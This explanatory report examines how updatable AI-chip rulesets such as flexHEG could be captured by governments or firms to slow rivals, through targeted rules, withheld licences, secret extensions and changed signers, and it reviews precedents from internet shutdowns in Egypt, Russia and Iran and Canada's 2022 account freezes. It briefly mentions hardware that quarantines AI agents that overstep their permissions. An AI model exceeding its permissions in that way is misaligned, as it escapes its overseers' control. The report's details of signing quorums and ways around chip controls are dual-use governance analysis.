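# Capture of AI chip governance for domestic power

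## How rules on AI chips could be updated, and what capture means

Some researchers have proposed adding a controller to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The controller would enforce a set of rules on what the chip may compute, called its ruleset, and would load any new rules that had the right cryptographic signatures. The most detailed of these proposals is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Its designers want it to let governments limit dangerous AI development, especially under international agreements. It would also work within a single country, where a person or group that got hold of the signatures could slow a competitor's data centre or cut off an opponent while every chip worked as designed.

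As of December 2026, no company or government was publicly known to have put an updatable ruleset of this kind into force on commercial AI chips. Evidence about how such a ruleset could be abused therefore has to come from the designs and from precedents, such as governments that ordered networks and banks to cut people off, or manufacturers that control the software on devices they have already sold.

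### AI chips as a point of control

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that carries out many multiplications and additions in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed for video games. Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

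Engineers measure the computation used in AI in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100 of 2022, would need about 800 years to reach that threshold. Developers therefore link thousands of chips in data centres, and a leading developer depends on hardware that it cannot easily hide or replace.

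*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware and gave three reasons why regulators focus on computing power. Large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity, suppliers and governments can refuse people access to advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations. The supply chain is also narrow. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips below the 14-nanometre class, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated advanced production. A requirement on a handful of manufacturers would therefore reach nearly every large developer, and anyone who controlled the regulator would have the same reach.

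### Digital signatures and signed updates

A digital signature proves that a particular party approved a particular file. The party holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it hands out. To sign, it runs the file through a hash function, which reduces any file to a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely. The party combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Any device that stores the public key can recompute the fingerprint and check that the signature matches both the file and the key. Nobody without the private key has a practical way to forge a signature that passes this check.

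Manufacturers already protect firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components, in this way. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two common safeguards. A device with Secure Boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. A device with rollback protection also rejects firmware older than the version number stored in its secure memory, so an attacker cannot reinstall an old release with a known flaw. Someone with physical access to the device can still sometimes get unauthorized code through by disturbing the voltage at the instant of the signature check. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has keys fused into it at manufacture and verifies signed firmware when it starts.

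FlexHEG would extend this practice from a manufacturer's code to a regulator's rules. A policy update is a signed change to the ruleset. A policy key is a secret key used to sign updates, and whoever holds one is a signer. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for checking an update. The chip computes the new file's fingerprint, ignores duplicate signatures and those from unrecognized signers, verifies the rest against its list of public keys, and accepts the file if enough signatures are valid. This procedure establishes who approved the update, but doesn't consider why they approved it or how the new rules would affect anyone.

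### The flexHEG proposal

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) was the first long account of an idea that David Dalrymple had developed. James Petrie wrote it with Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and with Dalrymple and Nora Ammann of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA then commissioned a three-part report, dated April 2025, on the concept, the engineering and the use of the technology in treaties.

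*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview in that series, proposes placing a small auxiliary computer, called a guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it. The processor would have access to all data and instructions passing in and out, and to part of the chip's internal state. It could encrypt the traffic, certify facts about it, or block it. A tamper-resistant casing, called a secure enclosure, would surround both parts so that an owner could not evade a rule by removing the guarantee processor and continuing to use the chip. If the enclosure's sensors detected an attempt to break in, the system would erase the secret keys inside. A stricter version would also ruin the chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

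The ruleset is software on the guarantee processor. One possible rule caps the computation going into any one model. A training run spreads over thousands of chips, and each guarantee processor monitors only part of it, so Petrie and Aarne sketch a shared log. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and attaches to outgoing data a list of every chip that contributed, with a figure for each. The receiving processor merges that list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip. Listing the chips separately prevents double counting. If one chip does 2,000 operations and a second adds 1,000 and sends the result back, a single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. When the sum of the entries reaches the cap, the guarantee processor blocks the next step. Other rules could restrict training data, model designs, training methods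 or the size of a linked cluster, or could require a safety test before a model runs.

In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) said that a chip's owner should be able to trust that no future update will turn it into a covert means of reading or altering the owner's data. The governing authority should be able to trust the chip to control availability, meaning whether a computation may run at all, even against the owner. Dalrymple also wanted policies disclosed, with no secret way to shut down a user. These conditions protect owners against spying and hidden shutdowns, but a restriction that the signers publish and sign correctly satisfies all of them, whatever its motive.

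There are good reasons to let the rules on AI chips change, although a fixed limit would leave much less to capture. Petrie and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody can predict which rules AI will need, and that programmable rules would avoid a build-up of outdated or blunt regulation. Developers would also look for ways around any rule. For instance, a limit on the size of one neural network partly misses a "mixture of experts", a system that divides its work among several networks with little traffic between them. A regulator who noticed this could redraw the limit. Updates could also repair security flaws. Dalrymple suggested new policies as often as every ten minutes so that authorities could respond quickly to an AI catastrophe. All of these uses require somebody to keep a working policy key long after the chips have left the factory.

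In the 2025 overview, the designers, Petrie and colleagues, acknowledge that a global regime to control computing would have "significant potential for abuse" and that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over the devices. They describe a milder configuration in which the chip verifies claims but enforces nothing, which would give states no new power to coerce. For the enforcing version, their main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule. That addresses the fear that one country will use the chips against another, but it does not protect a developer whose own government holds all the keys under a purely domestic scheme.

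### Development by late 2026

FlexHEG remains a proposal with some partial demonstrations. In April 2026, Ansari classed it as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari ranked schemes that require several parties to sign before a training run can start one step lower, as "speculative". FlexHEG's designers had started on a demonstration unit in 2024, built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000, but did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype could take high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use, but this is far short of a controller that can inspect and stop a frontier training run.

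Modest funding has followed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) opened a grant round for research on flexHEG's feasibility, and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for work that included designs and prototypes. Petrie and Aarne thought a serious outside effort would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

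They also hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but that date now looks unrealistic given their own estimate for building the controller into the chip. They allowed one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace older chips at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work in earnest, so one that began in December 2026 would finish between the summer of 2030 and the end of 2034. Changes to firmware, or a replacement for the network card that connects each chip to its neighbours, could arrive sooner, though the firmware changes would be less secure. Even then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would go on working for years with few or no guarantees.

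The closest commercial product to a guarantee processor is Nvidia's Sentry, which appeared in September 2026. It runs on a separate Nvidia processor, monitors AI agents and can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it oversteps its permissions (Lacsina 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*). Sentry shows that a major chip company will sell an independent hardware watchdog. However, it restricts the software agent, whereas a guarantee processor with a binding ruleset would restrict the chip's owner.

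Political interest in such controls is ahead of the engineering. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, July 2026) describes an American bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers models and would not create a chip ruleset, but it shows that legislators from both parties will consider giving an executive department the power to slow a company's computing. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that proposals for such switches leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut down and what would justify using them.

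### Capture: who might do it, and for what

Capture here means gaining control over who signs policy updates, or what they sign, and using that control for one's own advantage. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents through signed permissions to compute, calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". A captor could replace the signers with loyal people, or pressure, bribe or deceive the existing ones. Harsh rules, and foolish ones adopted in good faith, are not proof of capture. The same update might be an honest precaution in one country and sabotage in another, so an outsider would have to examine how the decision was made as well as the code.

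An administration, meaning the leader and appointees who currently run the government, would often find capture easiest, because it may already be able to appoint the signers, give them orders or dismiss them. A faction within the state, such as a security service or a group of officials acting without the government's knowledge, could not count on open orders, so it would need control of the key or of the few people who handle it.

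A firm might also capture chip governance. A chip manufacturer could hold the keys as part of ordinary engineering, as manufacturers do with firmware now, while a large AI developer might win influence over the experts who draft the rules. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that in shutdown systems generally, the party with technical control over the switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Legal independence for the signers would help most against an administration, but would do little against a manufacturer that writes the firmware that counts the signatures.

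The most obvious use of captured rules is to slow a business rival. Petrie and colleagues argue that a ruleset is normally the same for everyone, so its makers could not easily use it to exert arbitrary power over a particular actor. This argument is weaker in an industry with only a few large developers. Rules can depend on technical properties such as model design, training method or cluster size, and if only one company uses a certain training method, a rule against that method in effect targets the company. Whoever captured the rules could also favour chosen developers by restricting everyone and then exempting some. The 2025 overview includes a tool that would allow this, a list of specific workloads that authorities have signed as safe and that chips will always run. Such exemptions would attract less notice than penalties, since no company would receive an order to stop.

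Denying computing to political opponents would be harder through the chip alone. A guarantee processor handles data and instructions, and Petrie and colleagues concede that it cannot determine who really benefits from a computation. Petrie and colleagues had also argued in 2024 that the mechanisms belong in data-centre chips, not personal devices, and so would have limited use against ordinary political activity. A newspaper or an opposition party usually rents computing or subscribes to someone else's AI service, so a captor would need the provider's customer records, or a control aimed at particular devices, to target it. A hostile media owner or technology company with its own data centre would be easier to target.

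### From a signed update to a slowed data centre

In a hypothetical example, a country requires flexHEG controllers on all new data-centre chips and gives the policy key to a small safety agency. Two companies, Northfield and Alder, sell access to competing AI models, and Northfield's owner has fallen out with the administration.

After a minor AI accident at a third company, the agency's new head, a political appointee, proposes an update. Any model trained with more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP must carry a signed receipt from an approved safety test, and chips will slow down any model without one. FlexHEG's designers suggest required tests as one of its uses, so the proposal looks ordinary. The rule names no company, but it covers Northfield's model, which took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and not Alder's, which took 2.5 × 10²⁶. The only approved laboratory cannot test Northfield's model for another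 four months.

The agency's staff compile the new ruleset as version 41, sign it and publish it. Northfield's engineers read the file and understand how it will affect them. They would rather keep version 40, but it is about to expire, and the chips would then stop or fall back to a bare minimum, so they install version 41. The guarantee processor on every chip computes the file's fingerprint, verifies the signature with the agency's public key, confirms that 41 is higher than 40 and loads the rules. When Northfield restarts its service, the guarantee processors find no receipt attached to the model and trigger the slowdown.

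Hardware for that last step has been tested in simulation. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) limited the memory system of a simulated Nvidia A100 while it ran typical inference work. Shrinking a shared cache to an eighth of its capacity cut prompt-processing speed by up to 80%, and making the cache eight times slower to respond cut answer-generation speed by 80%. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. Ma and Forzani meant these controls as a defence against dangerous AI systems, and they suggest that a cryptographically validated order from a trusted outside authority could trigger them.

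With its chips running at a fifth of normal speed, Northfield needs five times as many to serve the same customers, and it cannot buy and install them in four months. Its older, ungoverned chips can do a little of the work. Opening the governed chips' enclosures would wipe the keys and might destroy the hardware. Northfield can ask a court to suspend the update, but the agency will point to a real accident, a plausible test and a rule that applies to everyone. By the time the judge has heard both sides, the laboratory may well have issued the receipt, and some of Northfield's customers will have signed contracts with Alder.

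## The update rules in the flexHEG proposal

In the Northfield example, a single agency wrote, signed and published the new rules. FlexHEG's designers wanted several major states to share that power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) develops a procedure in which each state can block the others. Most of the procedure's protection against abuse comes from the rivalry between those states.

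### How rules change and expire

In the basic configuration, a chip loads a policy update only if every signer has signed it. The update has an expiry date, perhaps three months away. If the signers cannot agree on a replacement in time, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension that keeps the current ruleset in force. The manufacturer puts the signers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly, so somebody has to choose the first signers before the chips go on sale.

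Unanimity lets any signer veto a new rule, which should keep out rules that serve one state's political goals. But it also lets the signer least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be, and every extra signer slows the talks. Aarne and Petrie consider accepting k signatures out of n instead, but then the other states could act together against one state, for instance by throttling a type of chip or model used mainly by that state. They see no clear way to guarantee neutrality apart from rules about future rules, which would be hard to build, so they expect every major state to insist on a veto.

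Updates expire because otherwise an owner who preferred the old rules could keep them. A clock inside the device counts down, and at zero the chip locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset, a permanent minimum of allowed computing. Requiring owners to prove which version they run would not be enough, because an owner could install the new version, prove it, and then go back to the old one. Even if the chip blocked going back, the owner could delay installing the update until competitors had bound themselves to it. Early versions might last only a month so that the signers could fix bugs quickly, and later versions might last longer.

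The expiry date also lets any signer stop all governed chips within three months by refusing to sign anything, and a state might do this after secretly disabling the controls on its own chips. Extensions remove most of this threat, but they make double signing possible, where all the signers approve a stricter ruleset and one of them then secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset for its own data centres. Chips running on the extension cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

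Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies, none of them complete. Requiring more signatures for extensions would mean that cheating takes more accomplices, but it would also let a smaller group withhold its signatures to make demands. With three signers and a majority rule, any two could make demands on the third. Chips could prove remotely which version they run, though an owner could report some of them lost in transit and move them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each policy key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number or date everything it signed and would not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

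In the engineering part of the series, Petrie and Aarne add two features that would matter a great deal to a captor. First, the number of signatures required could depend on the type of change. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while changing a number in a settings file, within a fixed range, might need a smaller one. Second, an update could change the approval procedure itself, including the list of signers.

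### Operating licences as off-switches

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops doing some or all work. A chip's owner controls what data reaches it, and so can block a "stop" message from a regulator. According to Petrie and colleagues, the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely is to make it stop by default and send it a new licence at intervals, so that an owner who blocks the messages shuts down their own hardware.

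One licence might cover only very large training runs and go to developers that have passed an audit, while another might cover any use of the chip. *Resourced Authority* adds a budget, so that the chip halts once it has used its allotted computing, even if the licence has not expired. The signers could then ration a company's computing as well as cut it off. Licences can also force updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence state the oldest version of the ruleset that the chip may run, so an owner still on version 40 would have to upgrade once the available licences required version 41.

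None of this needs an internet connection. Operators could carry licences in by hand or receive them through a data diode, a device that lets data into a network but not out. A secure clock or a counter of processing cycles would measure how long a licence had left. With a cycle counter, owners could save up usage by leaving chips idle. Petrie and Aarne regard this as a risk, though a company that expected trouble from the signers might want such a reserve.

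*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a version that would be harder to defeat, with thousands of small security blocks spread through the chip. Ansari says each block controls an essential circuit and halts it when the usage allowance reaches zero. To get a licence, the chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which are random numbers used only once. A data diode that only lets data in would block them, so this design fits poorly with data centres that allow no outgoing traffic. Each licence would presumably have to match one chip's nonces, so whoever signed licences could also single out a chip.

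Requiring more signatures on a rule change protects owners, because the old rules stay in force for the time being if nobody signs. A chip stops without a licence, however, so if a licence needs every signature, any signer can shut the chip down by refusing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* raises the possibility of requiring consensus among several independent entities before a chip may run. Ansari suggests that requiring approval from all or most of a set of governments could reduce any single party's control over shutdowns. That may be true of a majority rule, but if all must approve, one refusal stops the chip. Aarne and Petrie describe a safer arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep the chip running.

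### General rules and discretionary mechanisms

Aarne and Petrie distinguish a ruleset, which binds every user equally and predictably, from a discretionary mechanism, which lets an authority restrict particular devices more or less as it likes. A cap on the computation that goes into any one model belongs in a ruleset, while a licence that a national government issues separately for each device is a discretionary mechanism. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such licensing would give the government substantially more power over individual users, and that the government could abuse it.

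Discretion does help in cases that general rules cannot handle. If thieves take a shipment of chips, a general rule cannot switch off only those chips. A chip also cannot determine whether someone looking for a software flaw means to fix it or exploit it. A trusted third party could supply that context, but as Aarne and Petrie note, the third party would then in effect hold a discretionary mechanism.

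The laboratory in the Northfield example had this power. Version 41 was a general rule, but it depended on a receipt that one approved laboratory could issue quickly, slowly or never. A ruleset can therefore give someone discretion without naming them, and a reader who looked only at the code would miss it.

### Verification that an owner can refuse

In the milder, verification-only configuration, the guarantee processor produces signed statements about what the chip has done, and the owner decides whether to share them. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* bases its argument on this use. Developers could prove that a model had passed certain safety tests, and data-centre operators could prove that nobody had altered the workloads they host.

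With verification, an owner who thinks a demand for proof is illegal can refuse and the chip keeps working, whereas with enforcement the chip might stop before the owner reached a court. Verification doesn't need forced updates either, because each statement identifies the rules it refers to. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a configuration without forced updates would come closest to the spirit of the original flexHEG idea, in which chips would not make their owners report to the authorities.

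The flexHEG proposal would allow one addition, a binding commitment. A chip owner could voluntarily lock its own chips into a rule for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early, and prove to others that it had done so. A government could pressure companies into making these commitments, but it would have to do so again each time one expired.

Refusal can still be punished. Verification works only if it is backed by a penalty, such as sanctions between states, or a fine or a lost permit at home. The American bill that James described sets a top fine of $20 million a day, and at that rate four months of refusal would cost about $2.4 billion. However, a fine normally requires a named target and a legal basis, and the company can keep serving its customers while it appeals.

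### Speed, secrecy and the quorum

Dalrymple's ten-minute policy updates would not work with three-month lifetimes, because a new rule binds a reluctant owner only when the old ruleset or the current licence runs out. A ten-minute emergency response would need permissions that last about ten minutes. Petrie and Aarne describe a trade-off for regulators and operators, in which short licences bring new rules into force quickly but are a burden to renew. Short licences also give the target of an abuse less time to respond. A company with a fresh three-month licence has up to three months to go to court or rent computing elsewhere, but with a ten-minute licence it would have almost no time.

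Dalrymple's disclosure requirement has an exception for confidential material, such as the data in a security evaluation. The exception is sensible because developers could train their models to pass a published test, but a captor could also exploit the exception. Outsiders who read the policy would know that a model must pass the test but not what the test measures.

Another of Dalrymple's criteria was that the signers should be able to change the rules for signing, with "a quorum to change the quorum". A scheme could then start with one country or a few and add others later without new hardware. But a government that started as the only keyholder could refuse to share the keys, and one that had shared them might later persuade or pressure the other signers to give them back.

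### All the keys under one government

Suppose a country adopts this design for its own data centres and its government holds every policy key. The government might divide the keys among five ministries, so that each update still needs five signatures. Aarne and Petrie similarly discuss splitting one state's votes among several representatives in their international scheme, and point out that the state would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. If one leader can instruct or dismiss all five ministers, that leader effectively controls every update.

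**Signing a targeted rule** would be the most straightforward abuse. In the international design, a state whose industry stood to suffer would veto the rule, but here nobody with a veto has a reason to object. The government might not need a new rule. If an existing threshold in the settings file can range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the government could use the easier procedure for small changes to lower it from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, which would cover Northfield's model but not Alder's.

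Northfield would notice the effect immediately, as would any engineer who compared the old and new files, if the government published them. Alder would probably notice too, and might welcome it. Proving the motive would be much harder, especially if the rule relied on a confidential test.

**Refusing to renew** the ruleset would be clumsy, because its expiry would stop every governed chip in the country, including those of companies the government favours. If each device had its own licence, the government could let one company's licences lapse. The original safeguards allowed another state to issue the licence or a majority to extend the ruleset, but both depend on an issuer outside the government's control. A government could also renew a company's licences for running models and refuse those for training new ones. If it did this to Northfield, customers would see no interruption, but the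 company would fall behind over the following year.

The company would know as soon as a renewal failed to arrive, but the public would have less evidence. A targeted rule leaves a file that experts can inspect, whereas a refusal may leave no document, and officials can blame a backlog or an unfinished audit. Petrie and colleagues point out that producing a licence proves it was issued, but that proving nobody issued one is technically harder. Northfield could show that its chips had stopped, but it would struggle to show that it had never received a valid licence. A company that needs a signature every month also has good reason not to offend the government, so the government might rarely have to refuse anyone.

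**Secretly extending old rules** would help a favoured company instead of hurting a rival. Say Alder wants to run a new model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which under version 41 would need a receipt from the slow laboratory. The government publishes version 41 for everyone but privately gives Alder an extension of version 40. Alder's chips keep running under the old rules while Northfield waits. If the scheme uses licences with minimum version numbers, the government can do the same by sending Alder licences that still accept version 40.

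A majority requirement for extensions would not help, because the same government supplies the majority. Numbered signatures might help if someone independent could inspect the devices that hold the keys. Petrie and Aarne think that showing a signer had not approved some update would probably take hardware evidence from every device that contains the private key, but a government could keep an undeclared copy of that key.

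This would be the hardest of the four abuses to notice. Alder's engineers would know about it, but their employer benefits from it. Northfield has no right to inspect Alder's chips. Aarne and Petrie count on national intelligence agencies to look for cheating by other states, but within one country the intelligence agency works for the government that is cheating. The most practical check would be for every large data centre to regularly prove its ruleset version to somebody outside the government's control, such as an auditor who answers to a court. The proof could reveal the version number and nothing about the company's work.

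**Changing the set of signers** would appeal most to a government that expected to lose power. In the international design, every current signer would have to approve the change, so none could be removed without its consent. A government with all the keys could approve the change alone. Before an election, it could transfer signing power to a loyal security service or a party foundation. If it lost, its successor would inherit chips whose rules it could not change, because every later update, including one to restore the old signers, would need the new signers' approval. The successor would have to obtain the keys through the courts or by force, or replace the hardware.

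Engineers could detect such an update because it has to contain the new public keys. But the keys are just long numbers, and organizations also replace keys for ordinary security reasons, so engineers might not recognize a capture. Capture may not even require an update. The chip checks whether a signature matches a key, not who holds the key. If a president dismisses a signer and gives the key to a more obedient successor, the software doesn't change. Staff, journalists or legislators who follow appointments would have to raise the alarm.

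### The designers' answers to abuse

Aarne and Petrie expected that governments might abuse flexHEG, and some of their responses still apply within a single country. Confining enforcement to data-centre chips, or omitting enforcement altogether, would limit a government's power whoever held the keys. They are also right that a determined state can carry out surveillance without flexHEG. A baseline ruleset would limit what any signer could take away, though they doubt engineers could build one into the first generations of flexHEG.

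Other safeguards are lost when one country runs the system alone, because no foreign government can veto a rule or issue a licence that the home government has withheld. In principle, a country could let its chips accept foreign licences, but few governments would want another state to be able to override their own safety regulator. Aarne and Petrie also propose that states write limits on the system into national law or even their constitutions, which one country can do by itself. Its courts would then have to enforce those limits against the government, since the chip would load an illegal update if the signatures were valid.

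The flexHEG proposal also describes a possible benefit for domestic politics. If a country's military came to consist largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would in practice control the country. Hardware guarantees could help keep the systems under democratic, civilian command. This is a serious argument for the hardware, but it has the same weakness, because guarantees that an administration can rewrite on its own would not protect the country from that administration.

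The designers' broadest reply is that governments would adopt a system like this only if they had come to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear technology. Such governments would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and flexHEG could make it more private and transparent. That is plausible for a treaty between major powers. It is less convincing for a national scheme, partly because Petrie and colleagues imagine the technology arriving first through companies that want better protection for their models and through American export controls. Governments would then require the hardware for certain uses, and would negotiate an international regime only later, perhaps after a serious incident.

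On that path, one government could control the chips for years before a second state held a key. The early systems in the sketch mostly verify, which limits the danger, but the government could add licences or forced updates while it was still the only signer. It might not need flexHEG hardware to do this. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware could make existing AI chips require occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator.

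## Governments that cut opponents off from networks and banks

Governments have already done to internet users and bank customers much of what they could do to AI companies through captured chip rules. Egypt shut down almost all internet access in the country in 2011, Russia slowed one website in 2021, Iran moved from blackouts to access by permission, and Canada froze protesters' bank accounts in 2022.

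Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries during 2025, more than in any earlier year. They wrote the report for Access Now, a digital rights organization that has tracked shutdowns since 2016. CADE's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds* describes a shutdown as a deliberate disruption of online access. Access Now's count includes slowdowns and blocks on single platforms as well as blackouts. Each shutdown in the count roughly corresponds to one decision, so Iraq's 36 separate nationwide disruptions during exam season, meant to prevent cheating, count as six shutdowns.

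Of the 313 shutdowns, 64 (20%) accompanied protests or political instability and 12 (4%) accompanied elections. Six accompanied both, so the combined total is 70 (22%). Armed conflict was the most common trigger, accounting for 125 shutdowns. The 313 include 18 shutdowns that outsiders imposed across a border, and probably exclude some that went unreported. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish shutdown orders, governments acknowledged only a third of the protest-related cases.

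### Egypt's five-day blackout

Mass protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, began on 25 January 2011. On the evening of 27 January the government ordered internet providers to shut down, cutting off a country with 23 million users. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues reconstructed the shutdown in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (2013), using public records of the routes that networks announce to show which addresses they can reach. When a provider withdraws its routes, outsiders can no longer send data to its customers. Egyptian providers withdrew about 2,500 of the country's 2,928 visible routes within 20 minutes. Some also used packet filtering, which discards data in transit and is harder for outsiders to detect.

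Egypt's internet shutdown took no advanced technology. The undersea cables that connected Egypt to the world all led to one building, the Ramses Exchange, which the state telephone company controlled. Dainotti and colleagues concluded that the small number of state-controlled parties made the shutdown possible.

Private companies in Egypt had little legal room to refuse shutdown orders. The Global Network Initiative (2017) describes a 2003 telecommunications law that lets the government decide what counts as national security and shut down a provider's entire network. The regulator can suspend the licence of a company that disobeys, and companies that comply have a right to compensation. Vodafone said it was "obliged to comply" when the government ordered mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas, according to RCR Wireless' *Egypt restricts mobile operations*.

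Providers restored the internet on 2 February, after more than five days. By then the protests had grown. The shutdown did not save Mubarak's government, and he resigned on 11 February. Dainotti and colleagues say that the shutdown did not quell the protests and may have brought more people into the streets. Their suggestion about turnout is tentative because they studied network data.

### Russia's central filters and the slowing of Twitter

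Russia has thousands of separate networks, which made an Egyptian-style order harder to carry out. For years the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, sent providers a list of forbidden sites, and each provider blocked them with its own equipment. According to Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021), a "sovereign internet" law that took effect in November 2019 gave the regulator more direct control, and amendments in February 2021 allowed it to slow traffic. Providers installed filtering boxes, known by the Russian initials TSPU, that Roskomnadzor could operate itself.

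On 10 March 2021, Roskomnadzor began slowing Twitter on all mobile services and half of landline services. It said Twitter had left up about 3,168 posts containing illegal information. Global Voices notes that the regulator had also told social media companies to remove material about the protests in support of opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

*Throttling Twitter* (Xue, Ramesh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the boxes worked. When a phone opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the website's name unencrypted. If a box detected a Twitter name, it discarded any data above a set rate. To test this, the researchers recorded a visit to Twitter and replayed it between Russian connections and their own university server. The replay slowed to between 130 and 150 kilobits a second, although no data went to Twitter. When they scrambled the recording to make the name unreadable, the slowdown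 disappeared. At the throttled speed, their 383-kilobyte test image would take more than 20 seconds to load.

The boxes behaved almost identically across providers, which suggested central control, and a government official later confirmed it. Roskomnadzor meant to slow Twitter's short address, t.co, but at first the filter matched any name containing those characters, including microsoft.com and reddit.com. One provider, OBIT, had to route traffic around the boxes to fix an outage. Users could evade the slowdown with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the destination of their traffic.

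In April, Roskomnadzor threatened to block Twitter completely unless it complied by 15 May. Twitter removed 91% of the requested material, and the regulator lifted the landline slowdown on 17 May, after almost ten weeks. The pressure worked, but it also included the threatened block and a fine of 8.9 million rubles, so the slowdown may not fully explain Twitter's compliance. Xue and colleagues nevertheless treat the case as proof that throttling works as censorship. Compliance did not protect Twitter for long. OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) found that providers slowed the site again on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, and had blocked it by 4 March.

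### Iran's change from blackouts to permission

In November 2019, Iranian authorities cut most people off from the global internet for about a week but kept up the National Information Network, a domestic system of websites and services. During the protests of 2022, they shut down only mobile networks, and only at night, to limit the economic damage. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes a much harsher shutdown in January 2026, followed by a much more selective system.

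On 8 January, eleven days into anti-government protests, Iran's Supreme National Security Council ordered the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company to disconnect the country from the internet. By late evening, connectivity was below 1% of its usual level. The authorities also cut text messages, landline telephones and the domestic network, but state-aligned news agencies such as Fars and Tasnim kept posting on foreign platforms.

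About a week later, officials began restoring access through a whitelist, a system that blocks everything except approved services and users. Newsrooms and some businesses came back on 16 January, and Google Search returned two days later. Senior officials and loyalists had "white SIM cards" that gave them unrestricted access. On 12 February, after broader service had returned, traffic was still at 59% of its level before the shutdown.

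The government imposed another complete blackout, which it called a military necessity, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The blackout lasted until 27 May. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that, under pressure, officials extended the special SIM cards to some professions while most of the country remained offline. Wartime security is a plausible motive for this blackout, but the January one began before the war, during mass protests.

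In January, merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce had to present their business cards and register the addresses of their devices to get even a short period online, according to Filterwatch (2026). They also signed pledges about their conduct. In *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool*, Alimardani (2026) describes the Iranian government offering people connections in return for spreading its message.

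Iranian authorities also cut off individuals' phone service. Filterwatch (2024) interviewed more than fifty people whose SIM cards the authorities had deactivated, including lawyers and activists. One later target was Ali Akbar Gorji, a law professor who had commented on Iran's tensions with Israel. Radio Farda's *Speak Out, Lose Service* reports that officials told Gorji to delete critical posts and publish up to 20 supportive ones to get service back. According to IranWire, security forces block phones without court orders. Iran International found that some people could no longer receive court notices or use banking services that verify a mobile number. Ghazi's *Iranians Say SIM Card Cutoffs Have Become A Tool To Punish Critics* reported in August 2026 that the practice had continued after the blackout ended.

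### Canada's frozen accounts

In Canada, an elected government used a published order to cut a much smaller group of people off from their bank accounts. In early 2022, hundreds of vehicles occupied central Ottawa in a protest against vaccine mandates, and truckers blockaded border crossings to the United States. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act of 1988, which no government had used before. An accompanying economic order required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in the prohibited protests and to report on their property.

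The federal police gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and organizations, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts, according to Canadian Lawyer. The police passed on this information between 15 and 23 February. The government then revoked the emergency and ended the order.

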